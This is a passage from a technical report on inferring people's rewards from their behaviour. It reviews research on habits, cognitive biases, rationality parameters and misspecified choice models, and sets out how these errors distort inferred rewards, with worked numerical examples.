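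To test how much the reward contributed to the BPD's success, the researchers removed it and updated from the base distribution alone. At first this did about as well as the full model, but it failed once they removed the "stay" actions. The BPD's predictions therefore depend on the known reward as well as on watching the player. On the remaining actions, the BPD's top prediction was right slightly less often than the imitation model's.

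The imitation model predicted from the current state alone, so it learned what players do on average and couldn't adapt to the individual. An imitation model with memory would be a stronger alternative to the BPD, and someone with many recordings of the same task should try one first. The BPD is more useful for a new task with a known reward and few or no recordings.

In a simpler test with simulated people in the apple-picking world, the BPD also predicted better than the Boltzmann model when people chose their way round the obstacle at random on every trip. The BPD learned that these people always walked straight to their destination, whereas the Boltzmann model allowed for them to turn back at any step.

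### Working with a partner

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial players to cooperate with each model of people, then paired them with a simulated partner that imitated recorded human play. In all three kitchens, players trained with the BPD scored higher than players trained with the Boltzmann model. They came close to players trained with an imitation model, which needs a lot of human data, but didn't always match them.

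Giving the artificial player a memory of its partner's actions made little difference. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that players with a memory may be hard to train. The simulated partner may also have had few habits for the player to learn, since it imitated many people at once. The gain may therefore come more from practising with a wide variety of partners than from adapting to one.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, reached a similar result with a different method. In one of their kitchens, players can cook onion soup or tomato soup, and tomato soup takes many extra steps. Artificial players that had practised only with efficient partners always cooked onion soup. When a partner brought tomatoes, they added onions and made a worthless mixture. Yu and colleagues instead gave each practice partner a hidden preference,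 such as a liking for tomatoes, by rewarding it for randomly chosen game events. People who played with the resulting agent rated it the most helpful of those they tried.

For any fixed policy, there is provably a hidden reward that would lead a partner to follow it. A helper in the kitchen can therefore treat every habit as a preference without much harm, because the person will go for the tomatoes whether from habit or preference. But a program that is trying to learn what the person wants can't do this, because the person may love tomatoes or may not have noticed that onion soup is quicker.

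### When a repeated error looks like a preference

The Boltzmann model treats four days on route A as four separate decisions. Suppose we initially think A is equally likely to be worse than the other route, as in the last column of the table above, or better by the same amount. If the model gives the worse route a 20% chance of being chosen, each day on A multiplies the odds that A is better by four, and after four days they are 256 to 1.

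Under the BPD, the first day also gives odds of about 4 to 1. But the person was likely to repeat the first day's choice whatever the reason for it, so after four days the odds are only 6 to 1, and further days on A can never raise them above 7.4 to 1. The Boltzmann model assigns near certainty to a preference that doesn't exist if the person is repeating a mistake, while the BPD discards most of the evidence if the person thinks afresh each morning. Watching the same commute for longer can't show which is the case, although watching a different journey involving the same kind of road would add new evidence.

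Laidlaw and Dragan did not test reward inference. One obstacle is the amount of computation, because the training described above is for a single known reward. To infer an unknown reward, a program would have to repeat the training for every candidate or train one network that also takes the reward as an input.

Better models of habit can't remove the ambiguity completely. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour. They show that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce the behaviour we observed.

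A natural response is to prefer simple explanations, but this doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann list three very simple ones, which for the commuter would be:

- The person wants nothing, and takes A automatically.
- The person wants to take A each day for its own sake, and does so.
- The person dislikes taking A more than anything else, and always picks what they like least.

All three fit the data perfectly. A realistic account, in which the person wants to arrive early but overlooks route B, takes longer to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, and argue that choosing the simplest explanation will generally mean rejecting the realistic one. Their argument is partly informal, because the length depends on the programming language, and an artificial language could make any explanation short. They conclude that we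 need assumptions about people's rationality that we can't get from behaviour alone. The BPD makes one such assumption, that habits that lose a lot of reward are rarer than habits that lose little.

### Naming the bias

One way to supply the missing assumption is to specify which mistakes people make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models false beliefs and giving in to temptation. Evans and colleagues keep the Boltzmann formula for each action but discount future rewards hyperbolically, so a reward $d$ steps away counts for only $1/(1+kd)$ of its size. With k = 1 per day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.2 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the $110.

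In their main example, an imaginary person called Alice walks towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Someone who simply preferred doughnuts would have gone to another branch closer to the start, so Alice's route suggests temptation in a way that the visit alone does not. When an imaginary person ate doughnuts on two trips out of three, the model, which allows for temptation, gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café. A model without temptation inferred that they preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

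Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain paths like Alice's, after showing them earlier trips to the café. People rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. This shows that the model's inferences about others are much like people's, but both could be wrong about what Alice wants.

The method also depends on modelling the right bias. A student who expects to finish a paper in two weeks and misses the deadline may have underestimated the work. A program that models only temptation might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to argue for learning the planner from data instead.

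They represented the planner as a neural network and tried two assumptions to get around the ambiguity. In one version, they knew the reward for some tasks and used those tasks to learn the person's planner. In the other, they assumed the person was close to optimal and learned the planner and rewards together. Both versions also assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. The tests used a small grid and simulated people with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness.

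Learning the planner led to better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network was a much less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and this loss was far larger than the gain. Shah and colleagues concluded that an exact model with a slightly wrong bias was the better choice, and suggested a compromise between learning biases and assuming them.

### Learning from behaviour with known rewards

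*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to infer the reward directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. The training examples come from tasks where the reward is known. On Shah and colleagues' grid, this came close to the best possible result for every simulated bias.

They also tested the network on a simulated robot arm. In some tasks, the demonstrations always reached for the wrong place, at a point determined by the right one, such as its mirror image. Conventional imitation would learn to go to the wrong place. The network learned to undo the error, and did much better with systematic errors than with very noisy demonstrations. An error that a person always repeats is therefore easier to correct than a random one, as long as different goals still lead to different behaviour and we have examples with known rewards.

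The main drawback is the number of examples needed. With demonstrations that circled the wrong position, a network trained on 1,280 reaching tasks moved the arm 93% of the way to the target on average, and one trained on 80 tasks moved it 81% of the way. For the harder task of picking up an object and moving it, the figures were 78% and 50%. Each task also came with 10,000 states labelled with their true reward, and these labels are easy to produce in a simulator but hard to collect from people.

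The method assumes that people make the same kinds of errors in the training tasks as in the tasks of interest, but a commuter may have different habits in a driving simulator than on a real road. Schwarzer and colleagues used only simulated demonstrations, so their results can't show how many tasks would be enough with real people.

### Biases that belong to one person

Errors can also recur because someone consistently overlooks something. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that a driver forms a simplified picture of the road, which leaves out some objects, and plans as if the picture were complete. The driver keeps the same picture for the whole drive. If $C$ is the picture and λ describes the driver's biases, the probability of a series of actions is

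$$P(\text{actions} \mid \lambda) = \sum_C P_\lambda(C) \prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This has the same structure as the BPD. The sum over pictures is outside the product over time, so a driver who overlooks the ice at the first corner also overlooks it at the second.

A driver is more likely to form a picture that leads to good driving and contains fewer objects. The biases λ make the driver more or less likely to notice some kinds of object. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers on a grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice, and tried to recover each driver's biases from 125 drives.

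The method accurately inferred a bias to ignore cones, but was less accurate for a bias to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was ten times that for hitting a cone, so even drivers inclined to overlook parked cars usually noticed them, and their behaviour gave little evidence of the bias. The tests also included artificial drivers in scenes from real traffic recordings. The reward was known in all these tests and only the biases had to be inferred, so the method never had to distinguish a bias from a preference.

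The model in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own β, so it can represent someone who pays close attention to one feature and little to another. If a person teaching a robot to carry a cup never keeps the cup away from a laptop, they may not care about the laptop or may not have thought about it. To help tell which, the robot collects further demonstrations targeted at what the first ones left unclear. The program fits a single reward to both sets but lets each feature's β differ between them, so low attention to a feature in the first set doesn't have to mean a low reward weight.

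This depends on the person's attention changing between the two sets while their preferences stay the same. A false belief affects every comparison, so Marklund and Van Roy's rater who is wrong about the map would need something stronger, such as seeing the true map. An analyst can use the same idea without a robot, by showing the commuter the travel times for both routes and recording another week of journeys. If the commuter switches to B, taking A on the first four days was probably a mistake. If they stay on A, they may prefer it, or the habit may be stronger than the new information, and the easiest way to find out is to ask them why.

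## Checking how far a wrong model moves the inferred reward

No model of choice describes a real person exactly, so an analyst also needs to know how much a given mismatch (called misspecification) matters. That depends on what the inferred reward will be used for.

### Four ways to score the same mistake

The diner's rewards are 2 for soup, 1 for salad and 0 for the sandwich. The first column lists the rewards inferred by three hypothetical programs.

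| Inferred rewards (soup, salad, sandwich) | Squared distance from the truth | Ranking of the dishes | STARC distance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 5 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 2 | Salad and sandwich swapped | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.4, 1.5, 0 | 0.61 | Soup and salad swapped | 0.29 | 1 |

Regret is what the diner loses if the program orders the dish with the highest inferred reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) scales regret so that 0 means the program does as well as it would with the true reward, and 1 means it does no better than ordering at random.

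The squared distance ranks the three programs incorrectly. The first has the largest distance, though it only doubled the scale, while the third has the smallest and orders the wrong dish. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reject the measure because two very small rewards can be close together and still rank everything in opposite orders.

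They use a distance called STARC instead. To compute it, they remove from each reward everything that can't affect which policies are better, such as a constant added to every dish's reward. They then scale what is left to length 1 and take half the distance between the results. A STARC distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 means they rank them in exactly the opposite order.

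The second program has a worse STARC distance than the third but no regret, because its mistake does no harm while soup is on the menu. If the kitchen runs out, the program orders the sandwich. Regret is the right measure for a reward that will be used once, in a known task, and the ranking is the right one for a reward that will be used elsewhere. The squared distance makes sense only when the goal is to recover the reward values and something other than the choices fixes their scale.

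### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward. They measure the error in the model by its KL divergence from the person's real policy, which is the average of the logarithm of how much more probable the person's actions are under the real policy than under the model. If θ* is the true list of reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred one, they prove that

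$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

where π* is the person's policy, π̃ is the model, and the average is over the states the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the reward parameters change, and the proof requires it to be above zero for both the person and the model, a condition called strong log-concavity.

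With unlimited data, the condition on the model is enough to prove the bound. The fitted parameters minimise the model's average loss, and because the loss has curvature of at least $c$, it rises by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance from its lowest point. The bound follows because the loss at the true parameters exceeds the minimum by at most the KL divergence.

The multiplier 2/$c$ can be very large. Suppose a rater with β = 1 and a 2% lapse rate compares two answers whose rewards differ by 8, and a program assumes the rater never lapses. The divergence is only 0.0255, but the program infers a gap of 4.56 instead of 8, a squared error of 11.8. The logistic model's curvature at a gap of 8 is 0.000335, so the bound allows a squared error of up to 152. The bound is tighter for answers closer in reward, where the curvature is larger.

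For sequences of actions, $c$ may not exist. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample in which a person on a small grid should go up if a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. As the parameter rises, "up" becomes less attractive and then more attractive again, which breaks the condition. This can happen whenever one action leads to several worthwhile goals.

Without the condition, nothing limits the error. Hong and colleagues prove that for any task with continuous actions, any model and any set of demonstrations, there is a person whose policy differs from the model as little as we like but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. Suppose actions run from 0 to 1, and the person wants low numbers but greatly overvalues a narrow range of actions next to 1. If the only demonstration falls in that range, the program will infer that the person wants high numbers.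 The range can be so narrow that overvaluing it barely changes the person's policy.

Such a person would almost never produce that demonstration. The action has the highest probability density, but the peak is so narrow that it contains almost no probability. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and expect it to be rare in practice. It is more a reason to avoid relying on one or two demonstrations than a reason to doubt reward inference in general.

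### What survives unlimited data

Another approach is to assume infinite data and ask which mistakes still lead to the right answer, as Skalse and Abate (2023) did for the action-level Boltzmann model in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

| What the program has wrong | Recovers the best policy? | Recovers the ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| β, if the person's real β is the same in every state | Yes | Yes |
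| The form of the noise, if the best action is still the most common one in every state | Yes | Not in general |
| How much the person discounts the future | Not in general | Not in general |
| Where each action leads | Not in general | Not in general |

The first row is the scale problem again, since a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. The second row covers many of the alternatives in this report, including people who lapse or who are less precise in difficult states. The program will reach the right policy if the person picks the best action more often than any other action and every action has some chance of being chosen.

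The soft Bellman model tolerates less misspecification. It also recovers the ranking when β is wrong, but people who follow this model may often choose a worse action because that action leads to many continuations, so the second row doesn't apply. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no misspecification.

These guarantees hold only in the environment that produced the data. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can guarantee the right policy once the dynamics or the discount change, even when the model is correct. The cheque example, in which using one β for easy and hard comparisons ranked A above B, is consistent with the guarantees because the program ranked every pair that people had compared correctly and made its mistake on a pair that nobody had compared.

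The last two rows are more worrying, because analysts usually pick a discount factor out of convenience. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that, however small the error in the discount, there are rewards for which the STARC distance comes as close as we like to 0.5, the second program's score in the diner table, or exceeds it. The same is true of small errors about where actions lead. In 2023 they had supposed that a discount close to the real one would give a reward close to the real one.

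For example, suppose someone can borrow 1,000 now and repay 1,010.10 next year. The loan is worth nothing at a yearly discount factor of 0.99 and 10.10 at 0.98. If the person plans with 0.98 and the program assumes 0.99, the program will infer a reward of about 10 for borrowing itself. This error is only 1% of the loan, but it is larger than the rewards at stake in small choices, such as whether to buy a coffee or take the bus.

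The two sets of results look so different because they measure error on different scales. Hong and colleagues bound the effect of a wrong discount by a quantity proportional to the largest possible reward, so their bound grows with the loan. Skalse and Abate measure the error relative to the amount still at stake after large sums cancel out, which can be tiny. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real data seldom provide, and that nobody has shown how often strong log-concavity holds.

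The bounds are also loose. In Hong and colleagues' grids, which have five actions, rewards up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound on the divergence is 75,000 times the error in the assumed dynamics. An error of 0.01 would allow a divergence of 750, so the bound rules out almost nothing. An analyst learns more by fitting the reward with two or three plausible discount factors and seeing which conclusions change.

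### Why a wrong β still does harm

Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β can badly damage reward inference, which seems to contradict the table above. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward with a free scale and a single β throughout, and their experiments relax all three assumptions.

With little data, the program's confidence depends on the β it assumes. If a person with a β of 0.5 chooses between two options 2 units apart, they pick the worse one 27% of the time, so in five choices the worse option wins the majority about 12% of the time. When that happens, a program that assumes a β of 5 will favor the wrong option at odds of at least 22,000 to 1. With the right β, three wrong picks and two right ones give odds of only 2.7 to 1, so the program still has reason to hedge or ask again. After thousands of choices, the majority is almost certainly right, and the program reaches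 the same answer with either β.

Ghosal and colleagues prove the general version. If someone picks an option whose reward is Δ below the best, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−βΔ), so each mistake counts more heavily against the true reward as the assumed β rises. They also argue that the true reward remains a best fit at any β if the person never errs, but this leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. With two options, a reward gap of 2 always fits a correct choice better than a gap of 1, even when the true gap is 1. Their simulations are better evidence that underestimating β is fairly safe.

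In those simulations, a person moved around a 10-by-10 grid with squares of four colours, and the program had to infer the value of each colour from five pieces of feedback, considering 1,000 candidate rewards. When the person was much noisier than the assumed β of 1 implied, regret was far higher than with a β fitted to the person. When the person was more reliable than that, regret was about as low as with the true β, but the squared error in the inferred reward rose. Assuming too low a β is therefore safe for choosing a policy, though it makes the estimated reward values less accurate.

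All the candidate rewards also had the same length, so the program couldn't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward. A wrong β can then change the inferred relative values of the colours even with unlimited data. Normalising the rewards in advance is common, and it removes the theorem's protection.

Mixing kinds of feedback does the same thing. Suppose A is better than C by 2 and B is better than C by 0.1. The program learns about A and C from demonstrations, which have a β of 0.1 because the controls are awkward, and about B and C from comparisons, which have a β of 10. If it uses a β of 1 for both, it will infer that A is better than C by 0.2 and B is better than C by 1, so it will rank B above A however much data it has.

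Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person with those two β values and let the program choose which kind of feedback to request. The person could also press an emergency stop, with a β of 1. Using the right β to choose the questions was particularly important, because a program that assumed a β of 1 for every kind of feedback underestimated how much it could learn from comparisons. In another simulation, where the program overestimated every β, using the right β to interpret the answers mattered more.

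Even when all kinds of feedback share one β, the most informative kind depends on the value of β. If β is high, the person chooses reliably, and a demonstration reveals the most because it is a choice among every possible path. A person with a low β often demonstrates one of the many paths that reveal little, so a well-chosen comparison reveals more.

They also ran a small study in which seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five known rewards, with slippery controls for the demonstrations. The program fitted β on four of the rewards, then used it to infer the fifth. The fitted β worked better than a β of 1 for demonstrations, made no real difference for comparisons, and helped most when the program chose what to ask. The method requires people to pursue an assigned reward, and they may be more or less careful when pursuing their own.

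### People who err in ways the model leaves out

Fitting β has limited benefit if people's errors aren't random. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and the illusion of control (treating chance events as more predictable than they are). They used 20 randomly generated tasks with ten states each and 64 possible rewards. A program assigned a probability to each reward based on up to 30 actions.

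The program's score was its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. A program that learns nothing and gives each of the 64 rewards a probability of 1/64 has a loss of 4.2. One that becomes sure of the wrong reward and gives the true one a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a loss of 6.9. When the program assumed the Boltzmann model with a β of 10 for a biased person, its loss could be higher than if it had ignored the data.

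A rough model of the person's bias often inferred the reward better than the Boltzmann model did. When the person was short-sighted, a model of short-sightedness usually did better even if it had the degree wrong. A model of someone who plans only a few steps ahead also did better when the person's actual bias was discounting the future too steeply.

Part of the damage may come from the assumed β of 10, which treats the person as highly rational. Ghosal and colleagues show that overestimating β is riskier than underestimating it. They simulated a person with two biases, short-sightedness and a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment. Average regret was 0.37 with β fixed at 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 when the program was given the exact biases, with standard errors of about 0.1. In that case, fitting β removed most of the extra regret caused by not knowing the biases.

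Calibrating β didn't help with optimists, who misjudge how likely good outcomes are. The β that fits them best changes from one reward to another, so a calibrated value doesn't carry over. For extremely short-sighted people, the Boltzmann model reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, but many different rewards fitted equally well and the program often chose the wrong one. Predicting a person's choices accurately is therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward is right.

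Chan and colleagues also found that some biases make a person's reward easier to infer if the program knows about them. In a simulated merge between two cars, with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all of them. The program's loss in inferring the reward was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for a program that had seen no driving. A driver who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake under some rewards but not others, and the loss fell to 0.690.

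The experiments in Hong and colleagues were more reassuring. The first used three small grids where a simulated person could stop at a nearby reward of 1 or take a dangerous route to a goal worth 3, with a 30% chance of slipping on each move. The simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too steeply. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew with the divergence between the person and the model, and small divergences gave small errors. The same held in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, when simulated players misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning.

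They then recorded ten people playing a simplified version of the game. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching pads off to one side. The researchers trained a program to imitate all ten and used it in place of a real person, then tested a series of models that mixed near-perfect play with more and more of this imitation. The inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate as the share of imitation grew.

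That pattern is partly due to the design. The last model in the series was the policy that had produced the data, so it had to be right. A real analyst improves a model by adding a lapse rate or a habit, which may bring it closer to the person's behavior in some states and further away in others. There was also only one number to infer, with no large sums that could cancel out.

### Options the person never considered

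A model can describe the noise in human choices correctly and still assume the wrong choice set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheap, larger packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

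Freedman and colleagues simulated people walking across four grids with patches of lava. Each person chose the best path in their own choice set, and a robot inferred the reward using a different choice set. The table shows how much worse the robot did, in units of reward, than one using the real choice set. Each row covers 24 runs.

| The robot's assumed options | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
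|---|---|---|
| Some of the person's options, no others | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's options, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Each has some that the other lacks | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's options, plus others | No | 0.23 |
| Each has some that the other lacks | No | 2.06 |

The median was 0 in every row, so the wrong choice set usually changed nothing. The first two rows cancel out because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns one case into the other. One run with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the average in the last row. In the worst cases, the person had only bad paths to choose from and took the least bad, but the robot's set contained nothing worse, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible.

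A more natural mistake was also harmful, with a regret of 0.67. The person considered only paths that ended at the square marked "goal", but the robot assumed they had also considered stopping elsewhere.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set because this avoids the case in the last row. Zimmermann and Frejinger's route-choice test supported this, but the peanut robot also assumed too large a set. Including an option is risky when it is clearly better than the person's choice and they either may not have known about it or couldn't have chosen it. It is worth asking people whether they had noticed each of these options.

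### Testing the models against each other

An analyst can run this kind of experiment before trusting an inferred reward, and Chan and colleagues' design serves as a template:

1. List several accounts of how the person might choose, with parameters from pilot data where possible. For example, easy pairs give a lapse rate.
2. Draw a set of true rewards that includes close calls in both directions.
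3. For each account and each reward, simulate as many choices as the real data will contain, of the same kinds.
4. Infer the reward from each simulated dataset under every assumption in turn, not only the correct one.
5. Score the results by the measure that matches the reward's use, and compare them with a program that ignores the data.

Suppose raters compare answer A with C, and answer B with C, but never A with B. The system will show users whichever of A and B has the higher inferred reward. There are three possible models of the raters: a Boltzmann model with a β of 1, the same model with a 10% lapse rate, and one in which β falls to 0.4 whenever A is involved, because A is long and technical. There are also two possible true rewards. In the first, A is better than C by 2, and B is better than C by 1. In the second, A is better than C by 1, and B is better than C by 2.

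Each cell shows A's inferred lead over B with unlimited data, first when the true lead is +1 and then when it is −1. Bold marks the wrong winner.

| How raters really choose | Program assumes Boltzmann | Program assumes lapses | Program assumes A is hard to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | +1.0, −1.0 | +1.4, −1.4 | +4.0, **+0.5** |
| 10% lapses | +0.8, −0.8 | +1.0, −1.0 | +3.3, **+0.5** |
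| A is hard to judge | **−0.2**, −1.6 | **−0.2**, −2.0 | +1.0, −1.0 |

For instance, when A is truly better than B but hard to judge, raters prefer A to C 69% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Under the plain Boltzmann model, A then leads C by 0.8 in reward and B leads C by 1, so the model wrongly ranks B above A.

Lapses hardly matter for this decision. Modeling them wrongly moves the lead by 0.2 to 0.4, and the sampling error with 100 comparisons of each pair is already about 0.4. Ignoring difficulty can put B first when A is better, and assuming it when it isn't there can put A first when B is better. The analyst should therefore find out whether A is hard to judge before trying to measure lapses.

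An easier solution, judging by the table, may be to compare A with B directly. The better answer then wins more than half the time under all three accounts, so the analyst would identify it whichever account they assume. If A is hard to judge, the better answer wins only 60% of the time, and the analyst would need about 200 direct comparisons to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference.
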